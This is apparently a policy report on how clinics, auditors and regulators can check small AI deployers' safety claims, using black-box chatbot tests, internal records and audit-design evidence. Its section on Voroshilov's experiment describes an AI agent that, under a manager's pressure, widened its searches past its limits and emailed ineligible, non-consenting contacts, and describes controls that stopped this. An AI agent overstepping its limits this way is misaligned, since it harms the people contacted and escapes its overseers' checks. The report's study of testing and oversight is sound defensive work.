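All seven signs come from enforcement experience, and investigators select cases because something has already gone wrong. LRN reports that nearly 90% of the organisations sentenced since 1992 had virtually no compliance programme. This might mean that programmes prevent crime, or that prosecutors decline to charge companies that have good ones. The figure also leaves out law-abiding companies without a programme. Politics affects the selection too. The Trump administration has ended or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases, according to a count by the campaign group Public Citizen described in *Trump administration has dropped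 or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases* (Jaeger, 2026). A company's absence from enforcement cases is therefore poor evidence that its claims are true.

Few if any studies measure how often the signs mislead. If honest small firms lack training records as often as firms with paper-only policies do, missing records do not help distinguish the two. Enforcement cases cannot show whether this is true, because investigators seldom examine honest firms. A researcher would have to record the signs at a random sample of deployers and then test the controls at all of them, including those that looked sound. Until someone does, a clinic that sees one of these signs has reason to ask for the review log, but not to accuse the firm of anything.

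### Employees and customers as sources

Someone inside the firm usually knows when a control has stopped. MORSECORP's head of security exposed the gap between its score and its practice. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees revealed 17% of them, more than either the financial regulator or the auditors did.

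Financial rewards seem to encourage people to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. In health care, which involves a great deal of government money, employees revealed 41% of the frauds in the study, against 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly after reporting the fraud.

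An employee of the chatbot firm would have less to gain. The False Claims Act would not normally apply if the clinics pay with private money, and the FTC has no reward scheme. Even a 30% share of DoNotPay's payment would have been only about $58,000, little compensation for losing a job. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays for tips about fraud on investors, but only when the penalties exceed $1 million. The Justice Department's fraud division also plans a whistleblower programme for substantial tips about business fraud (Appel, 2026, *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo*), but a few unread conversations are unlikely to qualify.

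Small firms also find it harder to protect employees who report problems. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors to ask whether a company has an anonymous reporting channel, whether employees feel comfortable using it, and whether the company trains them on anti-retaliation laws. An anonymous channel offers little protection when only one person reads the queue, because the founder will know at once who reported that it had gone unread. In the EU, the AI Act extends general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Companies with fewer than fifty workers generally do not have to set up an internal channel, so the support lead would probably have to go to an authority. A clinic could make reporting easier by naming in the contract a member of its own staff whom the firm's employees may contact about safety, and by barring the firm from punishing employees who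 do so.

An employee's report still needs checking. She may have a grievance against the founder, or may not know that a colleague took over the reviews. But she can tell an auditor which weeks to examine in full.

Although customers see less of the firm's work, they see more of its results. In Evolv's case, a student's stabbing showed a school that the scanner could miss a knife. A patient might tell one of the clinics about a dangerous chatbot reply before the firm's staff open the queue. The clinic could then track that report from start to finish, a test the Justice Department suggests for company hotlines. It would send the firm the worrying conversation, note who answered, and count the days until somebody changed the chatbot.

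## What can the deployed AI system itself show?

A clinic that cannot see the chatbot firm's records can still test the chatbot by asking it questions. This is a *black-box test*, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs. The firm does not have to cooperate, and the founder does not choose the questions. Such a test can disprove some safety claims within minutes, but checking others requires the system's settings and logs.

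### Apps, seals and children's data

Privacy researchers tested products against developers' promises before chatbots became common. Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, examined 5,855 free Android apps for children. The developers had all agreed, as part of a Google programme, to comply with COPPA, the US law that generally requires a parent's verifiable consent before an app collects personal information from a child under 13.

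The researchers ran each app for ten minutes on a phone that recorded which data the app read and where it sent them, while a program supplied random taps and swipes. Random taps do not count as a parent's consent, so any app that sent out the phone's location during the test did so without consent. About 5% of the apps sent location or contact details this way, and 40% sent some personal data without standard encryption. Overall, about 57% were potentially breaking the law.

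The word "potentially" is needed because COPPA has exemptions that an outsider often cannot assess. In a trial on 401 apps, the tapping program failed to trigger 34% of the data transfers, and a human tester missed 20%. A clean result was therefore weaker evidence than a bad one, as it is when testing a chatbot.

Reyes and colleagues also found 237 apps certified under the official self-regulation scheme for COPPA. Of these, 24 (10%) sent location or contact details without consent, twice the rate among all the apps. Ten of those 24 were certified by TRUSTe, which had certified only 24 of the 237. Without TRUSTe's apps, the rate falls to 14 in 213, or about 7%, so most of the difference came from one certifier. Apps with other certificates still behaved no better than average.

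TRUSTe had also done badly in an earlier test of websites. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) used data on about half a million sites from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software gave each site a fresh email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and checked the site's downloads for spyware. By that measure, 5.4% of sites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of sites without it. A seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones, but about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had this seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones.

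Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the sites with the most to hide are the keenest to get an easily obtained seal. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. A rival scheme, BBBOnLine, vetted applicants in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. The sample is too small to show that BBBOnLine's members were better than average, but they were not significantly worse.

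TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion when an early version appeared. It replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one first had to change its policies, practices or website. But rewording a policy would count as such a change. A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules did not restrict spam or spyware, so a site could keep the promises behind its seal and still fail SiteAdvisor's test. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A clinic that receives a certificate from the chatbot firm should therefore ask whether the certifier checked anything beyond the firm's own answers.

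### Testing chatbots against their own rules

Many recent tests concern companion apps, chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. The companies behind two of them, Replika and Nomi, say the apps are for adults. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), an analysis of such apps' policies, found that neither company described how it would detect a child. Common Sense Media, a US group that assesses technology for families, tested both apps and Character.AI in 2025, according to The Star's *AI companions present risks for young users, US watchdog warns* (2025). Futurism reported that all three relied on users to report their own age. The age question was operating, but its design was too weak to keep children out, because a twelve-year-old could get in by typing an earlier year of birth.

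Some much smaller companies make stronger safety claims. *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) reviewed dozens of companion and roleplay platforms, some built by one person. Many claimed to have robust safety policies but required no verifiable proof of age, often asking users only to tick a box. These are among the few tested deployers as small as the chatbot firm, but the reporters chose them for a story about risky apps, so they are probably worse than small deployers in general.

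A tester can also check how a chatbot responds to evidence that its user is too young. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) describes 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. The companies' policies barred children under 13, except that Google allowed them with a parent's consent. The researchers sent messages such as "i am 9 years old" and then asked the chatbot to estimate the user's age. After such explicit statements, the estimates were 93% to 99% accurate, but none of the chatbots blocked the user. These companies are far larger than the chatbot firm, but a clinic could copy the method by choosing a written rule, creating the situation it covers and recording what happens.

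Test results are harder to judge when a rule sets no numerical threshold. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) points out that the main laws and codes on protecting children online do not specify an acceptable error rate for age checks. Britain's Online Safety Act, for example, requires some services to use checks that are "highly effective". A tester who finds that a check misses 8% of children has a useful measurement but no legal pass mark.

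Outside tests can have quick consequences. In November 2025 the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the Singapore toymaker FoloToy, had explained how to find and light matches and had discussed sex in detail. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reports that OpenAI, whose model powered the toy, suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. The National (2025) reported that some of the sexual conversations lasted more than ten minutes, so a tester who asked only one question might have passed the toy.

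The most systematic test of long conversations comes from Singapore's media and technology regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play people in suicidal crisis in 960 twenty-turn conversations with public chatbots. A second model marked each reply for harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a suicide plan or presenting the chatbot as a substitute for professional care. Replika received at least five marks for harmful behaviour in 77% of its conversations, and the three Character.AI characters did in 85% to 93%. The general-purpose models GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did in 17% and 10%.

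The failure rates depended heavily on how failure was defined. If a single harmful mark had counted as a failure, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 would have failed almost half of their conversations. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harm, but they did not check the second model's marking of the conversations, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The test used clinical standards instead of each company's own rules, so it shows that some products were dangerous but not that their companies had broken a written promise.

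*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, judged Replika more favourably than the Singapore study did, finding that it had strong guardrails but encouraged dependency. Both verdicts can be right about what each group tested. In the Singapore study, Replika averaged 6 harmful marks per conversation when the simulated user was thinking about suicide and 18 when the user had a plan, so a tester who tried only the milder conversations would have found it less harmful.

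### Three hundred dosage questions

The clinic in the running example wants to test the claim that the chatbot never gives dosage advice, so it first has to decide what counts as advice. "Take two tablets" clearly does, but "most adults take two tablets" and "stick to your usual dose" are arguable. The clinic should settle such cases before it sees any replies, because otherwise it may excuse the ones it did not expect.

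Suppose a tester then asks 300 varied questions and a nurse finds no dosage advice in the replies. By the auditor's formula for clean samples, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. To lower it to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 clean replies. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6% and disprove the claim that the system "never" gives dosage advice, so the clinic could stop testing there.

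The limit applies only to questions like those the tester asked, and strictly it requires that they be a random sample from a larger pool. If she makes up all 300, they may include no misspellings, no Spanish and no messages from frightened parents. Real questions from past patients, with their names removed, would be a better pool. But if only 2% of those concern insulin, a random sample of 300 will include about six, so the clinic should test the most dangerous subjects separately.

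| Clean result | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 varied questions | 1% of questions like those |
| 30 insulin questions | 10% of insulin questions like those |
| 20 long conversations | 14% of long conversations like those |
| No questions since the firm changed the model | No limit for the new version |

The same 300 replies can therefore be reassuring about dosage questions overall but provide little evidence about insulin. They also provide no evidence about how the system responds to the fifteenth message in a conversation, when the patient has refused three times to phone the clinic and is asking again. Testing this requires long conversations, and each conversation counts as one trial however many replies it contains, because the replies influence one another.

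The result also goes out of date when the system changes. Liao and colleagues note that companion apps and the models behind them change without public version numbers, so an outsider may not know that her results are out of date. The clinic can repeat a smaller test at intervals. If a change introduces a fault that affects 5% of dosage questions, 50 random dosage questions have a 92% chance of triggering it at least once. The tester should vary the wording each time, since a firm that knows the questions can fix those 50 replies and leave the fault in place.

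### What a chat window cannot reach

The dosage claim is unusual because it concerns only the chatbot's replies. Most safety policies also make promises about other things, such as how data is handled. Seewa AI, a companion app that one developer built in three weeks, told its users that all conversations were encrypted and stayed between them and the chatbot. Its developer, Noé Campo, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he could read every conversation and needed to encrypt everything as soon as possible. A tester could have chatted with the app for a month without discovering this.

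Staffing is just as hard to see from outside. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to four companion-app companies asking detailed questions about July to September 2025. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. Neither company had red-teamed (tried to provoke harmful behaviour from) all the models it used. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users who mentioned self-harm to help. A black-box test could have revealed the missing referrals, but not the lack of safety and moderation staff or the incomplete red-teaming.

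The regulator relied on the companies' answers and did not inspect their systems. Most of the answers were unflattering, which makes them more believable. The questions also had some effect. According to eSafety, Character.AI introduced age checks and removed the chat function for under-18s, and Chub AI withdrew from Australia. The chatbot firm's clinics lack the regulator's legal power, but they could write similar questions into a contract.

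A clinic can test part of the review claim from outside by planting a case. A tester posing as a patient tells the chatbot on Monday morning that she has doubled her insulin and feels faint. If the support lead phones the clinic that afternoon, the software flagged the conversation and someone read it. If nobody calls, the clinic knows that a real patient would have gone unprotected, but not why. The software may have missed the message, the support lead may have missed the flag, or she may have read it and judged it harmless. Planted cases also cannot show whether the firm tested its last prompt change before release, because an untested change can still work well.

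Liao and colleagues also could not tell whether the failures came from the apps' instructions, the models' training or the product's design. An investigator needs internal access to find out which control failed, or whether there ever was one.

### The same agent with and without its limits

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) describes an experiment that shows what a tester can miss without the settings and logs. The experiment used an AI *agent*, a system that carries out a task in several steps by using software tools. Voroshilov simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, a part-time compliance consultant and a database of 415 invented contacts. The agent could search the database, look up portfolios, read documents and send emails, which went only to a log.

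The agent's task was to email quarterly results to clients. Recipients had to be existing clients, count as professional investors and have agreed to receive marketing. Only 14 of the 415 contacts met all three conditions. In one version of the experiment, the agent's instructions included a sentence listing these conditions. In the other, the instructions said only that the agent "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". The firm's legal duties were the same in both versions, but the second version didn't tell the agent about them.

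A simulated manager then complained that the agent had reached too few people. The manager's messages became more insistent, at one point asking for "a serious number by end of day", but the manager never gave permission to ignore a limit or named a group to add. Voroshilov ran most versions fifteen times, because the same agent can behave differently each time.

| Pressure from the manager | Limits in the instructions | Runs with widened searches | Runs with emails to ineligible people |
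|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stated | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| One request to contact more people | Stated | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Two requests for livelier emails | Stated | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Three complaints about numbers | Stated | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Six complaints about numbers | Stated | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Six complaints about numbers | Left out | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

In the version with six complaints, the agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions stated its limits and in 13 of 15 when they didn't. If the instructions made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about once in 400 such comparisons. The paper's abstract gives the first figure as 2 of 15, which matches the version with three complaints. The correct figure makes the gap slightly smaller but supports the same conclusion.

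In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people, 206 of whom were ineligible. The firm could not show that 131 of those 206 had consented to marketing, and the rest were ineligible for other reasons. Direct marketing without consent can be a criminal offence in Hong Kong, with a maximum sentence of three years.

Every run with at least three complaints about numbers also included a search that dropped one of the limits. When the limits were stated, such searches returned up to 213 ineligible contacts, though the agent usually did not email them. A compliance officer reading the sent emails would have missed these searches, because each email was well written, contained the right figures and did not show the contacts the agent had found and discarded. Comparing the recipients with the consent records would have revealed the unlawful emails but not the searches, which are an early warning that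 the agent is one step away from a breach.

The missing sentence closely resembles a paper-only policy. A firm can have a correct consent rule in its compliance manual but never give it to the software that chooses the recipients. Suppose the chatbot firm adds an agent that invites patients to book check-ups, and its policy promises to contact only those who have agreed. A checker who reads the policy and ten invitations will find nothing wrong with either. She also needs to read the agent's instructions and compare its searches with the list of patients who opted out.

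### Four controls, and what removing them showed

Voroshilov then added four controls to the version without stated limits:

- The authorised task and its limits appeared in the agent's instructions at every step, instead of once at the start.
- The search tool refused any search that went beyond the eligible clients.
- A log recorded what the agent was allowed to do and what it did.
- A final check compared each email's recipients with the limits before sending it.

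With all four controls in place, the agent never widened its searches or emailed an ineligible person in fifteen runs. It reached all fourteen eligible clients in thirteen runs and missed some in the other two. It took about twenty steps per run, while some runs without the controls took more than a hundred.

Voroshilov removed some of the controls to see which ones mattered. Without the restriction on searches, the agent widened its searches in 11 of 15 runs but never tried to email the extra people. With only the log and the final check, it widened its searches in every run and tried to email ineligible people between two and twelve times per run. The check blocked every attempt, which was enough to protect outsiders, but in two runs the agent reached no one and so didn't get the work done.

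Voroshilov's tests support the conclusion that the final check prevented the harm without either the stated limits or the search restriction. They do not establish his broader conclusion that each control is sufficient by itself. He did not test the search restriction alone, and a log by itself cannot stop an email. He also did not test the repeated instructions alone, and breaches still occurred in 4 of 15 runs when the limits were stated only once, at the start.

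There are other reasons for caution. Voroshilov was the only author, scored the results himself, and sells advice on AI governance in Hong Kong, so he benefits if firms want controls like these. Almost all the runs used one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He reproduced the failure on OpenAI's older GPT-4o only twice, and both runs hit a length limit. The contacts and the manager's complaints were invented. He also never tested the agent with its limits left out and no pressure, so the experiment cannot show how such an agent behaves under normal conditions.

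He did publish his code and logs, and he reported faults in his own simulation. One fault hid the ineligible contacts from the agent, which made the agent look safer than it was, so he discarded 45 runs. The experiment is good evidence that this failure can happen and that cheap controls can prevent it, but it does not show how often real firms leave the limits out.

Voroshilov also found that changing only the contacts' consent records changed which rule the agent broke. With one set of records, it ignored the rule about professional investors but respected consent. With another, where ignoring the investor rule would have added few names, it ignored consent in all fifteen runs. A test of the chatbot firm's agent at one clinic may therefore reveal little about how the same agent would behave at a clinic with different patient records.

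### What to ask for

A checker with the firm's cooperation should request five kinds of record, but she should still run a black-box test by talking to the chatbot herself. When KORA, a child-safety testing project, examined eleven AI apps that children use, the apps' settings and policies looked safer than their conversations, 47% of which failed. *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* (korabench) describes the method.

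| Record | What it can show | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current instructions | Whether the prompt forbids dosage advice | The founder may have added the line that morning |
| Tool permissions | Which patient records the system can open and which messages it can send | A second account may have wider access |
| Logs of conversations and tool use | What patients read, and what the system tried to do | Someone may have deleted entries |
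| Change history | Which version the tester questioned, and what has changed since | The model provider may have altered the model without notice |
| Model provider's usage records | How many requests the firm sent, when, and to which model | They may not contain the conversations |

The reviewer should get the system prompt from the running system, because a copy in the policy folder may be a year old. She should then check it for each promise in the policy. If the policy rules out dosage advice but the system prompt never mentions it, the firm may be using a filter instead, and it should be able to show her the filter blocking a reply. If there is neither an instruction nor a filter, the firm is relying on the model's default behavior to keep the promise.

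Permissions are usually stronger evidence than instructions, because a tool that cannot open a record cannot leak it, even if its instructions fail under pressure. But settings can be wrong. Of the 1,280 children's apps that Reyes and colleagues found using Facebook's software, only 75 consistently switched on its option for marking an app as child-directed. The checker should therefore ask an engineer to attempt something forbidden, such as opening another clinic's patient list, and see whether the system refuses.

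Logs let an assessor test the dosage claim on far more replies than 300 questions would produce. A computer can search a year of replies for drug names near numbers, and a nurse can read the matches. The search would miss "take two of the white ones", so the nurse should also read some replies that didn't match. The log needs to record what patients saw after any filtering, along with the system's searches and blocked actions. At Voroshilov's simulated firm, an ordinary set-up would have kept the sent emails but no record of the searches behind them.

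### How far to trust the records

The firm controls most of these records, so a dishonest founder could write a better prompt for the visit and remove it afterwards. The change history makes this harder to hide, particularly if an outside code-hosting service keeps the dates. The checker can also ask test questions the following week to see whether the chatbot behaves as it did during the visit. The firm could send a daily copy of its logs to storage that its staff cannot edit, though this protects only entries that reached the log.

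The model provider's usage records are useful to compare with the firm's own log because the firm cannot edit them. Suppose the log contains 9,000 chatbot replies for June, but the provider counted 12,000 requests. The extra 3,000 might be retries after errors, staff tests, or separate requests that decide whether to flag a conversation. They might also be conversations missing from the log. The firm should be able to explain the difference, and the checker can test that explanation against one day's records. Likewise, if the firm says it ran 300 safety questions on 3 March, the provider's count for that day should include them.

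She should download the records from the provider's website while the founder is logged in, instead of accepting a spreadsheet. Even genuine records may contain only counts if the provider does not store conversations, and a firm that runs a downloaded model itself will have no provider records.

Providers also may not notice misuse that their records could reveal. Reyes and colleagues found that 19% of the children's apps sent identifying data to outside companies whose terms banned their software from such apps. Those companies received the apps' names along with the data, so they could have identified many of the offending apps and refused them.

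AI model providers may know even less about their customers. In 2026 PIRG tried signing up as a developer with five of them, and four asked "no substantive vetting questions", according to Futurism. Only Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. PIRG built a simulated talking teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under fifteen minutes each. A provider's file on the chatbot firm might therefore contain an email address, a payment card and a count of requests, but nothing to show that the users are patients.

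### The privacy cost

A checker could test the firm's promises against the chatbot's logs, but those logs contain what patients told it in confidence. Companion apps show how exposed such conversations can be. About a third of the photographs that users uploaded to Seewa AI were labelled "intimate", and Campo could open them all. Another developer, Rudolf Fancsiki, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he and his wife personally read the conversations that his roleplay app flagged. Many safety policies promise this kind of human review, which lets strangers read users' private messages.

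Some privacy promises contradict safety promises. For example, a firm may say that staff review flagged conversations and also that nobody will ever read what patients write. A clinic that finds both claims in one policy knows, without testing the system, that at least one is false.

A checker can limit the intrusion by starting with records that contain no patient messages, such as the system's instructions, permissions, change history and request counts. If she needs to see conversations, the firm can run her search on its own computers and show her only the matches, with names removed. A patient who describes a rare illness in a small town may still be identifiable. A nurse at the patient's clinic, who may already have access to the medical record, could read those conversations in the checker's place.

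The firm also has to decide how long to keep the logs. Nobody can check older replies if it deletes them after a week, but keeping them for ever means one break-in could expose every patient who has used the chatbot. It could delete the conversations after a few months and keep the dates, version numbers, flags and review times for longer. A checker could then still see whether staff reviewed the flags on time, but could no longer judge whether they responded correctly.

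## How could many small deployers be checked at a bearable cost?

A proper audit of the chatbot firm could take several days. A twelve-person firm could hardly pay for that every year, and no regulator has enough staff to do it for thousands of firms. Designing a cheaper scheme means deciding which firms to check, how deeply, and who pays. Economists have tested some of these choices in factories and other workplaces. None of their studies involved AI, but they show how auditors behave when the company they audit pays them, and what companies do after an inspection.

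### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to file a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times to measure emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200, while measuring a typical textile plant properly cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

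Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator over two years. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups of similar size. One group kept the old system. The other group's audits changed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
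- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the fund paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

Engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system and found that 29% of audits there had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new arrangement made such false reports 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on honest auditors joining the experiment.

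Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which included cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so an honest report put those plants at the greatest risk.

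The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on one another. Auditors who only received a higher fee could keep it and still accept a bribe, while repeat readings alone would leave them wanting to please a client who might rehire them. The package also did nothing about missing reports, since roughly 30% of plants in both groups filed none in a given year.

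An AI scheme could copy the design by having deployers pay into a common fund that assigns each of them an assessor. A second assessor could then repeat one audit in five. These repeat audits would be easier than the engineers' were, because emissions vary from week to week, whereas two people who export the same review log should get the same entries. The effect on deployers' conduct is less certain, because few of them face a penalty as severe as losing their electricity.

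### Which auditors report more violations

Multinational companies often send auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed more than 10,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, comparing different audits of the same factory. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the multinational did, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Teams reported about one more violation for every seven extra courses their best-trained member had taken. Teams with at least one woman reported 6% to 7% more violations than all-male teams. Auditors found slightly more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, but the difference could have been chance.

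The study counts reported violations and has no independent measure of the true number. Still, it suggests that who pays auditors matters less when they visit and inspect. The result differs greatly from Gujarat's, probably because an auditor there could sell a report without taking the readings. A scheme for AI deployers could, at low cost, rotate its assessors and train them to read a chatbot's instructions and logs. Central payment would matter most if assessors had begun competing by selling favourable reports, as DeepDelver alleges happened with Delve's audits.

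### Random and targeted inspections

Government inspectors are not paid by the companies they visit, but there are far too few of them. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that safety inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar workplaces they had not chosen. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

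The state chose companies to inspect at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from, so they had to build the comparison group by matching companies on features such as industry and region. For that reason, the Department of Labor rated the evidence as moderate in a review published under the same title.

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that chose some of its inspections at random. The programme targeted workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the study. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. They estimated that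 the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where a visit would help most.

Choosing the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well. Regulators usually choose by past injuries, but a workplace with a bad record may not be the most dangerous one today, as Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) point out in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*. The choice matters because American inspectors reach fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee.

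Random inspections were less effective in Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment there, which doubled the inspection rate at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. When the state's inspectors chose which plants to visit, they went to half of them less than once a year but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the paper's simulations, the visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have.

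A regulator of AI deployers would not know at first which firms carry the most risk, because nobody records the harm each deployer causes the way American agencies record workplace injuries. It would have to choose its first inspections at random and learn from the results. It should also keep some random inspections afterwards, so that firms that look safe cannot count on being left alone. The American estimates cover only inspected workplaces, so they cannot show whether the chance of a visit changes how other companies behave.

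### Who checks the assessors?

If private assessors do the work, someone has to make sure they are competent. The Pentagon's planned cybersecurity assessments depended on private firms authorised by a non-profit called the Cyber AB. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined 11 of the 48 firms authorised by September 2023.

The Cyber AB had authorised all 11 without properly confirming that they had both a certified assessor and a certified quality lead. When a firm said it employed these people, the Cyber AB asked for their work email addresses and took any in the firm's usual format as proof. A former employee whose account was still open would have passed. The Cyber AB also could not produce a signed agreement and code of conduct for two firms, which its chief executive said might have been lost in a move to a new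 computer system. The 11 were not a random sample, so the results may not apply to the other 37.

The DoD Inspector General also watched government assessors examine three firms that wanted to become assessors. One firm had two employees and had not set the required time limit for closing unused accounts. The government team passed it because such a small company was unlikely to need the rule. The inspector general concluded that the firm should have failed. A scheme for small AI deployers would often face such cases, and it has to decide in advance how to treat them so that different assessors give the same firm the same result.

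Assessors were also scarce. GAO counted 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. Only some of the Pentagon's 200,000 or so suppliers would have needed an outside assessment, but the Pentagon had not worked out what to do if assessors could not keep up. Companies were booking assessments months ahead by January 2026, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting* (2026). A law requiring every small AI deployer to have an audit by the same date would create a similar queue and a market for assessors who work too fast.

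The Pentagon's cost estimates ranged from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type of assessment. GAO warned that small companies might stop doing defence work because of the cost. By July 2025, 21,535 companies had taken part in one free advice and training programme. Its advisers can help a company write the security documents it needs for certification, but this improves security only if the company then does what the documents describe.

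### A cheap tier and a tested tier

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme offers two levels of checking at very different prices. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, owns the scheme, and the company IASME runs it through licensed certifiers. Both levels cover the same five basic controls, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. For the basic certificate, a company answers a fixed set of questions, a director signs the answers and an assessor marks them. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests a random sample of the company's systems, typically about 10%, according to IASME.

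URM's *How much does it cost for a basic Level Cyber Essentials assessment?* lists the basic certificate at £440 for a company with 10 to 49 employees. One certifier, Forensic Control (2026), charges companies of that size £1,600 for Plus or £2,250 for both levels together. These prices exclude tax. A twelve-person firm can therefore have its basic security tested for a few thousand pounds at most, though the scheme doesn't cover what a chatbot tells patients.

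Even at these prices, few small firms take part. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), which uses government data, counts 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026, of which 15,185 went on to Plus. The certificates amount to about 52% of large employers, 7.4% of firms with 10 to 49 employees and 1.4% of those with fewer than 10. The true shares may be lower because one organisation can hold several certificates. About 29% of applicants said a customer, insurer or other outsider had required the certificate. A voluntary scheme for AI deployers would probably also miss most small firms unless their customers insisted on it.

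At the basic level, an assessor can reject an honest "no" but has little chance of spotting a false "yes", whatever the fee. The NCSC brochure *Cyber Essentials* puts the failure rate at 1.1%, which may mean that companies prepare well or that the assessment rarely detects problems. It also reports that organisations with the controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate, so the certificate may explain only part of the difference.

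Some companies have evaded the checks at the tested level too. According to IASME's *Important Update* (2026), when an assessor found missing software updates, a small number of companies installed them only on the sampled devices and passed the retest while their other devices were still exposed. Since April 2026, an assessor who finds a failure has had to retest the original sample and test a new random one. A company that fails twice also loses its basic certificate.

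The new sample makes this trick much harder. Suppose a company has 50 unprotected laptops, and the assessor samples five. If the company repairs those five and 22 of the other 45, a fresh sample of five from the 45 has about a 2% chance of containing no unprotected laptops. An assessor of AI deployers could apply the same rule. If a chatbot gives dosage advice in reply to 3 of 300 questions, its developer should have to pass a new set of questions as well as the original 300.

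Part of the scheme also resembles the Gujarat design, perhaps by coincidence. A company can apply through a central pool, where it pays IASME and cannot choose who marks its answers. IASME (2020), in a fee schedule last revised in May 2026, sets the certifier's payment at £195 for a small company. But certifiers still have a reason to be lenient, because applicants may instead choose and pay a certifier directly, and a certifier from the pool can later take on the applicant as its own customer.

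### Public tests, model providers and insurers

A public body could write one set of safety tests for all health chatbots. Clinicians would spend weeks choosing the questions and agreeing on what counts as a dangerous answer, but running the finished test on another chatbot would cost little. If the work cost £100,000 a year and covered 1,000 deployers, it would cost £100 per deployer. The test of companion apps by Singapore's regulator and FAR.AI shows that the approach is feasible, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation already publishes free software for testing AI applications. The body would have to keep some questions secret and replace them often, because developers would otherwise train their chatbots to pass.

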